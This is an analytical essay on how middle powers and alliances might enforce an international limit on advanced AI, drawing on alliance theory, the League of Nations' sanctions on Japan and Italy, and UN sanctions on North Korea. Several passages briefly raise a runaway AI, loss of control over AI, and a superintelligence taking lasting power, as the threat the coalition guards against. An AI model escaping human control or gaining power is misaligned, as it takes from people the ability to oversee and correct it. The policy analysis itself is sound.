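How much a supplier state would lose by joining an embargo depends on the defector. An embargo on a middling country would cost these suppliers little, but one on China would cost them more. China accounted for more than a third of the 2024 sales of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and bought about a fifth of South Korea's exports. Taiwan would be provoking a neighbour that claims its territory. Japan would risk a repeat of 2010, when China held back rare earths during a dispute over a fishing boat. If the defector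 were the United States, Taiwan would lose even more, since customers in North America provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024.

American pressure could push these governments in either direction. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how Europe, Japan and South Korea supply American industry with memory, optics and lithography and rely on it for processors, AI models and cloud services. In June 2026 a US directive told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. A Dutch or Korean minister weighing an embargo on American firms would have that episode in mind.

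The chip suppliers could end up like the Gulf states, which hosted bases that made American operations easier and were then hit by missiles. Retaliation against a supplier would more likely come through trade than drones, except perhaps for Taiwan. After 2026, a general promise of American protection is unlikely to satisfy the suppliers. They have good reason to ask for a written guarantee of compensation before they cut off anyone's supply.

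### Other middle powers

Countries such as Canada, Brazil, Australia and Poland would suffer from a runaway AI as much as anyone, and they also face domination by whichever superpower wins the race. If exposure were all that mattered, they should be among the states most eager to contribute to stopping an AI project. But they make few of the crucial parts and could not destroy a superpower's data centre. Britain and France have more military means, but far too little to counter American or Chinese retaliation. An exposed state without such means can offer money, inspectors, airfields or access to its market. Otherwise it has to ask a stronger state to act, as Israel's prime minister Ehud Olmert did in 2007 even though he had a capable air force.

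Middle powers could pool their resources, as in the agreement designed for them, but Washington may not welcome it. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that treats joining Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter seems aimed at a Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording is broad enough to cover an independent coalition against superintelligence too. It is not known whether Washington will send it.

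### The Vassal's Wager

Instead of joining the middle-power agreement, a country could ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower respects its independence after winning the race. The proposal for the agreement calls this the *Vassal's Wager*. The bet succeeds only if the superpower wins, keeps control of what it builds, and leaves its allies alone once it no longer needs them. A middle power has little influence over any of these. If each had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all three would be about one in three.

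A government might back a superpower even when it knows the odds are poor. Suppose it expects a 60% chance of staying independent if a coalition enforces a limit on everybody. If the coalition fails, it expects a 30% chance as the superpower's ally, but only 10% as a coalition member, because joining will have angered the superpower. If the coalition has a 50% chance of succeeding without this government, backing the superpower gives the government a 45% chance of staying independent, because it benefits from the limit if the coalition succeeds and keeps its patron if the coalition fails. Joining is better only if it raises the coalition's chance of success above 70%. India's membership might make that much difference, but Norway's would not. The coalition could make joining more attractive by reserving some benefits for members or protecting them if it fails.

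Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes something close to the wager but with more safeguards. It expects the United States to be the most likely builder of superintelligence and thinks middle powers should help it against China in return for lasting access to the best AI. It thinks these countries should be ready to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead if the United States breaks the agreement. Later, they might also demand kill switches on American data centres and a superintelligence designed to refuse to attack other countries. Forethought concedes that this last demand might mean the United States permanently handing power to AI, and that allies would struggle to verify it.

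This plan is more serious than hoping for mercy, but it conflicts with enforcement. Middle powers get their leverage by threatening to supply a superpower's rival, while an embargo depends on their refusing to supply a defector. Forethought does want middle powers to call for a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance, but it expects that Washington may refuse. Their leverage would also be shrinking by then, because the United States would need them less as it pulled ahead.

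A government that has wagered on a patron may still pay for enforcement, but only against the patron's rivals. If its patron is the United States, it would gladly help stop China's project but would have every reason to ignore a US breach.

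## When do states leave a threat to others, and when are they drawn into an ally's fight?

A country that relies on a superpower's protection may have to help it fight a war the country never wanted. Without such ties, governments may each wait for another to stop a growing danger. Europe experienced both problems within a generation. In 1914, the great powers followed their allies into a general war within about a week. In the 1930s, largely the same powers each tried to leave the job of stopping Germany to the others, until Germany had conquered most of the continent.

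*Buck-passing* means counting on other states to bear the burden of stopping a common threat. *Chain-ganging* means following an ally into a conflict because its defeat would mean one's own. A coalition against dangerous AI could suffer from either, and they call for opposite precautions. The coalition should bind members tightly to a common response if they are likely to pass the buck, but leave them room to stay out if they are likely to drag each other into war.

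### Why the same powers behaved differently in 1914 and 1938

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that having several great powers leads states both to leave threats to others and to be drawn into their allies' fights. Allies of similar strength need each other to survive, so none can restrain a reckless partner by threatening to stay out of its war. But a state facing a threat may also leave it to others, because several are strong enough to deal with it. Waltz thought a world of two superpowers would avoid both errors, because neither needs its small allies to survive and each is the only state that can stop the other. He did not explain when several powers would make one error rather than the other.

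Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, tried to supply the missing explanation of when states leave a threat to others and when they are drawn into an ally's fight. They drew on Jervis (1978), who had argued that states cooperate more easily when defence has the advantage over attack.

Suppose that country A attacks country B, and country C would be in danger if A won. If C believes that attack has the advantage, it expects B to fall within weeks, leaving C to face a stronger A. C must therefore fight from the first day, whatever the quarrel was about. If C believes that defence has the advantage, it expects B to hold out, and it expects A to be exhausted even if B eventually loses. C can therefore keep its full strength and decide later whether to fight.

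Before 1914 most European governments expected short wars and quick victories. During a crisis over Morocco in 1911, Russia gave France only lukewarm support, and French leaders concluded that losing Russia as an ally was more dangerous than being dragged into a Balkan war. When Austria mobilised part of its army against Serbia in 1912, the French leader Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador, "If Russia goes to war, France will also". The French defence minister scolded a Russian attaché for Russia's weak response.

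Russia's behaviour is a better test, because its generals changed their minds about which country Germany would attack. In 1910 they expected the main German attack to fall on Russia if war broke out over the Balkans, yet they resisted promising France an early offensive. When they later came to believe that Germany would attack France first, and that France might collapse quickly, they wanted a tighter alliance, although the immediate danger to Russia had fallen. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready and lost about 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Israel's raids on reactors suggest that the most exposed state acts, but Russia's case suggests that a less exposed state will act too if it thinks the exposed one can't hold out alone.

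Britain, protected by the Channel, sent only a small force at first and greatly increased its effort in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion. By the 1930s nearly everyone expected another slow trench war, and the other powers behaved much as Britain had.

France did not fight for Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of September 1938, although Germany would have needed most of its army to defeat Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions. Germany had 8 divisions to spare for the west, where France had a seven-to-one advantage, and 517 bunkers along the frontier. When France declared war over Poland a year later, Germany had 35 divisions in the west and 11,283 bunkers. The main change since Munich was that Britain had become willing to send an army. According to Christensen and Snyder, French leaders also preferred not to extend their fortifications along the Belgian border, because a gap there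 would oblige Britain to help defend it.

These beliefs about war were almost exactly wrong. Machine guns and trenches favoured the defender in 1914, while in 1940 German tanks and aircraft defeated France in six weeks. Christensen and Snyder suggest that leaders learned too much from the last major war, and that generals, who tend to prefer attacking, had more freedom from civilian control before 1914. Belief in quick conquest spread a Balkan war across Europe, and the later belief in strong defences let Germany take its neighbours one at a time. By 1941 about 40% of German steel came from outside the country's 1937 borders.

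A serious difficulty for the theory is that governments sometimes chose their beliefs to suit their policy. During the Munich crisis the French army's chief, Maurice Gamelin, warned his own politicians that attacking the German frontier would be a bloodbath, but told the British Prime Minister that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder admit that the wish to pass the buck often drove such estimates, but they argue that the French also sincerely believed in defence. If France had only wanted to avoid casualties, it could have abandoned Poland and hoped that Hitler would turn on the Soviet Union. That seems right for 1939, but the theory still rests on two wars among mostly the same countries.

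### What survives the criticism of 1914

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the outbreak of the First World War, its standard example. Christensen and Snyder replied in the same issue, in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, that they had tried to explain only why the war spread to the whole continent, not why it began. Their 1990 article does call the war largely the result of alliances magnifying local disputes, so Tierney's reading was understandable.

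Some of their own evidence also counts against the image of prisoners pulling one another off a cliff. In 1912 France was urging Russia to be firmer, rather than being dragged along by an ally. Many historians also think German leaders wanted a war in 1914, or at least accepted a high risk of one. The war therefore broke out more because of what particular governments wanted than because of the alliances.

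The narrower claim about the spread of war is much harder to dismiss, since Russia's hurried invasion is hard to explain without its fear that France would fall. Tierney's criticism also does little to weaken the account of buck-passing in the 1930s. This suggests that close ties within an AI coalition probably wouldn't be enough to cause a first strike on a data centre, but they could turn one member's strike into a war involving all the members.

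### Fast and slow AI races

Christensen and Snyder wrote about armies, and applying their theory to AI is an inference. The nearest equivalent to a military advantage for attackers is a belief that a small lead in AI will quickly become decisive, perhaps because AI systems will speed up AI research. If the theory carries over, governments that believe this are likely to form tight coalitions and act before the evidence is complete. Governments that expect the danger to grow slowly, with many chances to correct a mistake, are likely to wait and leave the early burden to others.

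Taiwan could draw the United States into a war, as Austria-Hungary drew in Germany. If American leaders believed that losing TSMC's factories would give China a permanent lead, they would have to defend Taiwan no matter how the fighting started. They could make their help conditional if they thought they had ten years to build replacements.

The military situation in the region, by contrast, favours waiting. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies the theory to America's allies there and expects them to pass the buck, because defence is stronger in the region. Japan's and South Korea's generals might therefore advise waiting while their AI advisers advise against it. The theory gives no rule for weighing the two kinds of advice.

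Urgency also does not always stop states from leaving a threat to others. Russia hurried in 1914 because it thought France would lose without its help, and a chip supplier might likewise think an embargo would fail without it. But sabotage needs only one competent state, so even a frightened government can leave it to another. Rapid AI progress should therefore produce close cooperation on chips, and on defending the countries that make them, but not necessarily on sabotage.

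Waltz's point about two superpowers holds when one of them breaks the AI limits, since the other has nobody to leave the threat to, but not when a third country breaks them.

Governments could misjudge the speed of AI development as badly as earlier governments misjudged war. Their longest experience of stopping a dangerous technology comes from nuclear programmes, which usually take years. Western governments argued with Iran over enrichment for more than two decades before anyone bombed its plants. Officials who worked on that dispute may expect a similar amount of time with AI and could miss the last moment when a strike would still work. Governments could also overestimate how fast AI is advancing. AI companies that want public money, and armed forces that want new weapons, have reasons to tell leaders that a lead will soon be decisive. A government that believed them too readily might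 attack a project that posed no danger.

Gamelin's two briefings suggest a way to tell honest doubt from an excuse. A government that cites long timelines when asked to join an embargo, and short ones when asking its parliament for AI funding, is probably trying to leave enforcement to others.

Jervis also thought that states cooperate more easily when they can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes this hard, because the same chips can run hospital software or train a forbidden model. Monitoring would help even if it never caught a cheat, because governments could see which data centres they didn't need to fear.

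### Waiting for rivals to weaken each other

An ordinary free-rider wants the job done and would be glad if the states doing it lost little. Some states have instead stood aside because they hoped to gain from the losses of those who fought.

Stalin said in 1925 that if war came the Soviet Union would have to act, but "we shall be the last to do so". His support for Czechoslovakia in 1938 depended on France fighting too. Since Poland lay between the Soviet Union and Germany, France would have done most of the fighting. Some British strategists had a similar plan in the First World War, hoping to have the strongest army left when the time came to make peace.

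The United States and China could each prefer to let the other stop a third country's forbidden project. Suppose that each gains 10 if the project ends and that stopping it costs 8 in total, including retaliation. If they split the cost, each comes out 6 ahead. If one leaves the whole job to the other, it gets 10, which is 4 more than it gets by sharing. Now suppose each also counts half of its rival's loss as a gain for itself. Sharing is then worth 8 and standing aside is worth 14, so the advantage of standing aside grows from 4 to 6. A payment just large enough to win over an ordinary free-rider would no longer be enough.

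Smaller powers could have the same motive if the superpowers attacked each other's data centres. Each cluster destroyed in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would slightly narrow the superpowers' lead over them. That might please a government that cared mainly about its rank, but hardly one that feared losing control of AI altogether.

This strategy also fails badly when the waiting state misjudges the fight. Stalin expected France to hold out for a long time and was astonished when it fell. A year later he faced a Germany that had the resources of most of Europe. With AI, the waiting state might find that the defector had finished training and copied the model, or that the state that stopped the defector had seized its chips and become harder to catch up with. Splitting the burden step by step would reduce the temptation to wait, since each superpower could see that the other was doing its share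 before it did more itself.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies that have promised to help each other still fear *abandonment*, which means being left to face a threat or retaliation alone, and *entrapment*, which means being drawn into a conflict they do not want. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) explains why it is hard to reduce both. (Jack Snyder, who wrote with Christensen, is a different scholar.) A firm promise of support makes an ally less likely to leave, but it also encourages the ally to take risks. A vague promise keeps the ally cautious, but the ally may look for a better partner.

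A state's commitment to an ally also affects how its opponent behaves. Glenn Snyder points out that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more influence over its ally, while a firm, explicit one gives it more influence over its opponent. In July 1914 the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, wanted to restrain France and Russia without losing them, and to deter Germany without provoking it. He kept Britain's position unclear until late in the crisis, and his warning to Germany came too late to affect its decisions. Historians still disagree about whether an earlier warning would have prevented the war.

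An AI coalition would face this problem as soon as it promised to protect its members from retaliation. Few would dare to help with enforcement without that promise, but it would also give the most frightened member less reason to hold back, since the others would share the consequences. Protection could therefore make the free-driver problem worse even as it reduces free-riding.

### How often allies drag each other into war

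Many American critics of alliances fear entrapment, so researchers have looked for examples in the history of American wars. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every military conflict that involved the United States from 1948 to 2010 and asked how far its alliance commitments had caused it to take part. The United States had more than 60 formal allies in that period, but Beckley found only five possible cases of entrapment: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

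Even in those five, the United States had other motives, American leaders limited their support, or allies held them back. Beckley also found four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a commitment or restrained an ally. In the 1954–55 Taiwan crisis, for example, Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed Washington to make the Nationalist government give up some disputed islands near the Chinese coast.

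Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in a later RAND Corporation review, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* They define entrapment narrowly, as fighting to defend an ally that took risks because an American promise had emboldened it, and report that scholars have found no such case among American wars. But they think that concern for allies, or for America's reputation with them, helped bring the United States into Korea, Vietnam, Libya and two crises in the Taiwan Strait. Beckley's list includes Vietnam and the Taiwan Strait but not Korea or Libya, so the count depends a good deal on the researcher's judgement.

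Counting cases also gives a small naval crisis the same weight as a long war. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's remark that Vietnam is a pretty big exception. More than 58,000 Americans died there. Beckley's sample includes only conflicts the United States took part in, so it can't show how often alliances prevented wars or how often a wary government refused an alliance.

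The bigger limitation in applying these studies to AI is that both are about the strongest state in the world, which can usually refuse to join an ally's fight. In *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, Peh, Park and Paik (2026) discuss Tongfi Kim's 2011 finding that entrapment is rare. In Kim's account, a strong state worries about entrapment mainly because it has little fear of abandonment, and it also has the means to prevent entrapment. A weak ally has little control over its partner but still faces the consequences of what the partner does. Kim's example is Japan in the late 1950s, which hosted American bases and feared that they would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China.

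The usual counts are misleading for countries in Japan's position, because a host country can suffer most of the harm of entrapment before its government has decided anything. This happened to the Gulf states in 2026.

### A country that hosts the chips

South Korea has faced a choice similar to the one an AI host would face. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities, and Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery. President Kim Young-sam had earlier complained that Washington was too soft on the North, but Peh and colleagues report that his government changed course as war began to look likely. It resisted a rapid American troop build-up and the evacuation of American civilians, which might have convinced Pyongyang that an attack was coming. It also asked China to help restart negotiations and agreed to pay most of the cost of the deal that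 ended the crisis.

Later South Korean presidents also tried to influence American decisions. Roh Moo-hyun sent troops to Iraq in 2004 despite opposition at home, partly to soften Washington's policy on North Korea. When the Trump administration discussed military options in 2017, Moon Jae-in insisted that there be no military action on the peninsula without Seoul's consent, or at least prior consultation. No strike took place in any of these crises, though Peh and colleagues don't credit Seoul alone. In 1994, a visit to Pyongyang by former President Jimmy Carter and American fears of a major war also mattered.

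Suppose a US ally has a large chip factory and several data centres owned by American companies. A hostile state is close to finishing a forbidden training run. The United States intends to bomb the site with or without help, but would like to use one of the ally's airfields.

Suppose that ending the project is worth 10 to the host, and that it would lose 20 from retaliation against its factory and data centres. If it lends the airfield, it expects a 60% chance of retaliation, an expected loss of 12. If it refuses, the chance falls only to 40%, because American companies still own the buildings, so the expected loss is 8. The host also loses 3 by refusing, because Washington becomes a less reliable protector. Its total loss from refusing is 11, slightly less than the 12 from lending the airfield, so it refuses.

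Both totals are more than 10, so the host would be better off without the strike. Like Seoul in 1994, it has good reason to focus on restraining its ally, perhaps by pushing for sabotage or a negotiated halt. Washington might well mistake it for a free-rider, even if it wants the project stopped as much as anyone.

The host would agree to lend the airfield if the coalition paid for half the damage suffered by any country that helped. Its expected loss would fall from 12 to 6, leaving it with a net gain of 4. But it would have to trust the coalition to pay after the danger had passed, when the other countries would have less reason to be generous.

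A defector that still hopes to buy chips from the host's factory has a reason to spare it, but an embargo removes that reason. The United States is also less likely to abandon the host, since it could hardly let an enemy destroy a factory its own industry needs. That protection will weaken as American companies build more plants at home. A host would therefore do well to negotiate its guarantees early, while its factory is still hard to replace.

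### Which promises are safest?

Allies can reduce the risk of entrapment by limiting what they promise. *Unpacking Alliances* (Benson 2011) sorts military alliances from 1816 to 2000 by their purpose and by what obliges members to fight. An alliance may aim to deter an opponent from starting something or to compel it to do something, and its promises may be unconditional or apply only after a specified event.

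Members of unconditional alliances meant to compel other states were 249% more likely to start a conflict. These made up only about a tenth of the alliances, and the clearest example is the Pact of Steel, which Germany and Italy signed a few months before the Second World War. Alliances that made a specific demand before using force had no discernible link with conflict. Where members promised to help only if an enemy attacked, outsiders were 18% less likely to start a conflict with them. Small states that had such a promise from a great power were unlikely to suffer a violent attack, which is encouraging for countries that host chip factories. These are correlations. Germany wanted a war before it signed the Pact of Steel, so the treaty may have reflected that aim more than it caused the war.

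Enforcing an AI limit means trying to compel the defector to stop something it is already doing. The nearest parallel in Benson's work is an 1832 agreement in which Britain and France demanded that the Netherlands withdraw its troops from Belgian territory. If the Dutch refused, the two countries would embargo Dutch ships and French soldiers would expel the troops. The Dutch knew exactly what would end the pressure. An AI coalition could likewise name the data centre, the date by which it must shut down and the consequence of refusing. Its members would then know that they had not committed to a general war against the defector.

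The coalition's promise to defend its members should be separate, and only an attack on a member should trigger it. Benson found that alliances that allow members to strike first in self-defence can be associated with more violent conflict, even when they are meant to deter. Britain's 1939 agreement with Poland was one such alliance, because it covered any German action that threatened Polish independence "directly or indirectly". Similar wording about AI research that threatens a member would let one nervous government commit all the others to a fight.

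Allies also write conditions into their treaties that let them stay out of a war. The Triple Alliance of 1882 obliged Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy to help one another only against an unprovoked attack. In 1914 Italy decided that Austria had caused the war, so it remained neutral. In its 1954 treaty with Taiwan, America promised to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which left room for Congress to refuse. Beckley attributes much of America's success in avoiding entrapment to such loopholes.

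However, a loophole that protects one ally leaves another exposed. The usual exception for provocation would be especially damaging here, because bombing a data centre or crashing its software is clearly a provocation. If a member did either on the coalition's behalf, its partners might no longer have to defend it when it most needed them. The agreement would have to state that enforcement the coalition has approved does not count as provocation and that unapproved enforcement does, so that a government tempted to act alone would know it would face any retaliation without its partners.

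That makes approval the most important part of the arrangement. Joint decisions protect members from an ally's recklessness, but they take time and lose the surprise that Washington wanted before its 2026 attack on Iran. The middle-power coalition's plan to escalate together would spare governments from deciding under pressure only if they had foreseen the kind of breach that occurred. Otherwise each would have to decide whether the case was covered, as members of the League of Nations did in the 1930s.

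Leppo, in *Crafting Commitment*, studies how states use precise wording and shared institutions to manage both fears. In a survey of South Koreans, an ally's unreliability reduced support for military integration with it. An AI coalition would also need close integration for monitoring, shared intelligence and joint control of chips. A member that broke its word once could make the others reluctant to share the information the limit depends on.

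A workable compromise would be for host countries to consent in advance to some measures and keep a veto over others. A host might always allow its territory to be used for monitoring and chip seizures, while missile strikes would need its approval within, say, 48 hours. If it did not answer in time, the strike could go ahead from somewhere else, and the host would keep its claim to defence and compensation. Without that claim, a host that refused the use of an airfield would be left exposed to retaliation for a strike it had tried to stay out of.

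## Why did collective security fail in Manchuria and Abyssinia, and has the UN Security Council done better?

An alliance protects only its own members and can draw them into one another's disputes. After the First World War, governments tried a broader promise called *collective security*, under which every member undertakes to act against any aggressor, whoever the victim is. Members must act even if the aggressor is a fellow member, a good customer or a friend. A worldwide AI limit would need a similar promise, because the country that breaks the limit might be any of these.

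The League of Nations, founded in 1920, promised collective security in Article 16 of its Covenant. If a member went to war in breach of the Covenant, the others would treat this as an act of war against them all and immediately cut off the aggressor's trade and finance. They also promised to share the resulting losses and to support any member that the aggressor singled out for retaliation. But in 1921 the League's Assembly adopted guidelines that let each government decide for itself whether a breach had occurred.

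### Manchuria, 1931–33

On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in north-eastern China. They blamed Chinese soldiers, and the Japanese army used the explosion as a pretext to occupy Manchuria. Three days later China appealed to the League under an article that required a unanimous vote of the League's Council, including Japan's. In October the Council voted 13 to 1 that Japan should withdraw by mid-November, but Japan cast the vote against, so the resolution had no legal force.

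In December the Council sent a commission of inquiry led by a British peer, Lord Lytton. By the time it reached Manchuria in April 1932, Japan had set up a puppet state there, Manchukuo. Lytton's report, published that October, found that Japan had not acted in legitimate self-defence and that Manchukuo had not grown out of a genuine independence movement. The Assembly adopted its findings on 24 February 1933 by 42 votes to 1, with Siam abstaining. This time the League used a procedure that did not count Japan's vote. The Japanese delegation walked out, and in March Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

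Seventeen months after the explosion, the members had agreed not to recognise Manchukuo but had imposed no sanctions. Japan had never declared war, so governments could argue that Article 16 did not apply.

Few countries could have put much pressure on Japan. The United States bought more than a third of Japan's exports, mostly silk, but it was not a member of the League, and President Hoover opposed economic sanctions. The Soviet Union, which bordered Manchuria, was not a member either and was anxious to avoid war. Among the members, only Britain had a navy that could seriously threaten Japan's. But Britain's base at Singapore was unfinished, Hong Kong was exposed, and the financial crisis had forced Britain off the gold standard three days after the explosion. In February 1933 Britain stopped selling arms to both Japan and China, but it lifted the embargo after two weeks because no other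 large supplier had followed.

Smaller members such as Czechoslovakia and Spain pressed hardest to condemn Japan, because they feared the precedent and had little in East Asia to lose. Britain would have faced most of any Japanese retaliation, so the members that most wanted action were asking another country to take most of the risk. But free-riding explains only part of the failure. Many British and American officials cared little about Manchuria, or thought Japan had a reasonable grievance there, and would probably not have acted even if others had shared the burden.

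### Abyssinia, 1935–36

The League moved much faster when Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, on 3 October 1935. Eight days later it ruled that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* gives the vote as fifty to one, with Albania, Austria and Hungary abstaining. Sanctions took effect on 18 November. Members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods, and embargoed some of the materials it needed for the war.

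The League embargoed only materials that came mainly from its own members. The list covered mules, camels, rubber, tin and iron ore, but left out oil, coal, pig iron and steel. It also included aluminium, which, as Winston Churchill later pointed out, was almost the only metal Italy produced in surplus. Limiting the list made some sense, because an embargo is close to a weakest-link effort and outsiders could easily have replaced other goods that members refused to sell. But it let Italy keep buying the goods it needed most.

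On 2 November members discussed adding oil, coal, pig iron and steel to the sanctions, but put off the decision. In December the British Foreign Secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French Prime Minister, Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Italy a large part of Abyssinia, with economic control over much of the rest, in return for peace. Abyssinia would get a strip of land leading to the sea. French newspapers published the plan, and public outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign. A small country seems to have had little reason to give up its trade with Italy while the League's two leaders were offering Italy most of what it wanted.

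The League dropped the wider embargo in January 1936. According to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, Hoare's successor, Anthony Eden, proposed oil sanctions again in March but met fierce opposition in both the British and French cabinets. Italian troops entered the capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

Britain could also have used its forces to close the Suez Canal, through which Italy sent soldiers and supplies to East Africa. The Admiralty reportedly thought that this alone would force Italy to give in. But an 1888 treaty promised free passage to all ships, even in wartime, and closing the canal would probably have meant war. Britain expected to win, but it feared losing ships that it might soon need against Germany or Japan, and it doubted that France would help. So Italian troopships kept using the canal and paying the ordinary tolls.

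### Would an oil embargo have worked?

According to the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini said in 1938 that oil sanctions would have forced Italy to leave Abyssinia within a week. That was almost certainly an exaggeration. League experts estimated that Italy had at least 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes of oil and oil products in December 1935, while its forces in Africa used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. If the army had first claim on these stocks, they were enough for about two years of fighting, and the war lasted seven months.

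In February 1936 the experts estimated that an oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to take full effect, even if every country joined. An embargo imposed straight after their meeting would therefore have reached full effect at about the time Addis Ababa fell. An embargo by League members alone would work only if the United States kept its sales to Italy at their normal pre-1935 level. Otherwise, it would only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to buy.

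The American government asked companies not to sell more than usual but had no legal power to stop them. Brandon University's *Collective failure* reports that American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. Companies had a good reason to sell, since Italian oil prices rose by about 40% between June and November 1935, when an embargo was only a rumour, according to Ristuccia's figures. The Italian trade minister later wrote that all the big oil companies operating in Italy had promised to keep supplying the country whatever the League decided.

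Ristuccia points out that the League had no oil embargo during this episode, although the economic historian Charles Kindleberger described small American firms making large profits by breaking one. The incentive Kindleberger described was real, but his example doesn't show how well a coalition's oil embargo would have worked.

Ristuccia estimates that if the League had also embargoed coal, Italy would have been 2.4 million tonnes short over the eight months of sanctions, or 22% of what it needed. Industry needed 6.4 million tonnes, and other users, mostly heating buildings, needed about 4.7 million. The government could have kept the factories running by cutting heating roughly in half. The estimate assumes that Germany, which had left the League, kept up its supply.

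The working paper concludes that an embargo on crude oil depended entirely on the United States. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006), also considers the heavy residues left after refining, which Italian industry used, and finds that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that included them. A complete petroleum embargo with American help would probably have seriously damaged Italy's economy, but too slowly to stop an army that already had its fuel. Mussolini might have backed down before the damage came, but he had warned that oil sanctions would mean war.

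### Who paid for the sanctions?

Yugoslavia was one of the countries hurt most by the sanctions on Italy. Italy bought about a fifth of its exports in 1934 and only about 3% in 1936. Britain, which led the effort, sent only 2% or 3% of its exports to Italy. The League asked its members to buy more from the countries that suffered most, and Britain lowered its barriers to some Yugoslav farm goods, but these measures replaced only a small part of the lost trade. Germany bought much of the rest, which made Yugoslavia dependent on Germany instead.

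Coal exporters lost too, although nobody had embargoed coal. Italy earned less from abroad and preferred to buy from countries that were not punishing it. Its coal imports fell from 13.5 million tonnes in 1935, when it was building up stocks, to 8.7 million in 1936. Germany supplied about two-thirds of the 1936 total, and mines in South Wales lost most of a long-established trade. A supplier that joins an AI embargo could likewise lose customers, even for products outside the embargo, and the firms that replace it could keep them afterwards.

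### Why the members held back

Slow procedure explains the failure in Manchuria better than the one in Abyssinia. The League ruled against Italy within eight days, and most of the later delay was deliberate. Ristuccia explains that governments of the time believed in gradual pressure, which would give the target time to reconsider and spare their own economies unnecessary hardship. They also expected the war to last more than a year, so they thought they could add oil to the sanctions later. Early, complete sanctions would have left Italy less time to find other suppliers. Governments could easily make the same mistake with a training run, which might finish in months.

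Doubt that a wider embargo would work was reasonable, given the American position, but also convenient. The League dropped the wider embargo in January on the grounds that it would probably be ineffective, before its oil experts had met. Ristuccia believes that Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to join if they had wanted to, but admits this is debatable.

Free-riding mattered less than one might expect. Switzerland, Austria, Hungary and a few others opposed the sanctions on Italy, but almost all members kept to the measures they adopted, despite the losses. The clearest free-riding was over the risk of war. Dozens of governments voted to punish Italy, but in a war the Royal Navy would have done most of the fighting at sea.

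The most important cause was probably the wish to keep Italy as a partner against Germany. In January 1935 Laval privately gave Mussolini a free hand in Abyssinia, or so Mussolini understood it, in exchange for support against Germany. Britain and France tried to keep both Italy's friendship and a League able to punish aggression, and as a result lost both. Italy moved towards Germany, and few governments relied on the League again. More money for Yugoslavia would not have solved this, since the leading members did not want the sanctions to hurt Italy too much.

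An AI coalition could face the same conflict if Washington or Beijing needed the defector as a partner against the other.

### The veto

The founders of the United Nations tried to correct the League's weaknesses in 1945. The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every member, so governments no longer decide for themselves whether a breach has occurred. But any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block a decision by voting against it. The founders accepted this veto to get the great powers to join and stay. The United States had never joined the League, and Japan, Germany and Italy had left it. The veto also prevents the Council from ordering a war against a major power.

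As a result, the Council rarely acts against aggression, and it has backed a large war to reverse an invasion only twice. In 1950 it could recommend helping South Korea because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. In 1990 it authorised a coalition to expel Iraq from Kuwait, which *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?* (Hathaway and Patrick, 2025) describes as the response of a united international community. Under the UN Charter, members were meant to place forces at the Council's disposal, but no government ever signed the necessary agreement. Both resolutions left each government free to decide whether to fight, and the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves its members the same freedom.

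Hathaway and Patrick also observe that smaller states face real limits on their use of force, while the great powers, above all the United States, have a lot of freedom. Neither NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 nor the United States' invasion of Iraq in 2003 had the Council's approval.

### North Korea

For some years, the Council's sanctions on North Korea were a much better example of collective enforcement than anything the League achieved. The Council adopted them unanimously from 2006 to 2017, in response to nuclear and missile tests. It banned North Korean coal exports and, in December 2017, limited refined oil imports to 500,000 barrels a year, which was more than the League had dared to do to Italy. China accounted for about 90% of North Korea's foreign trade, so it gave up far more legal trade than any other member. But North Korea kept its nuclear weapons, and Chinese enforcement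 later weakened.

A panel of experts reported on breaches of the sanctions on North Korea, and the Council had to vote each year to renew it. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then firing North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), a sharply critical commentary, notes that the North Korea panel's last report had documented Russia's own breaches. The sanctions survived because they have no expiry date. Ending them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

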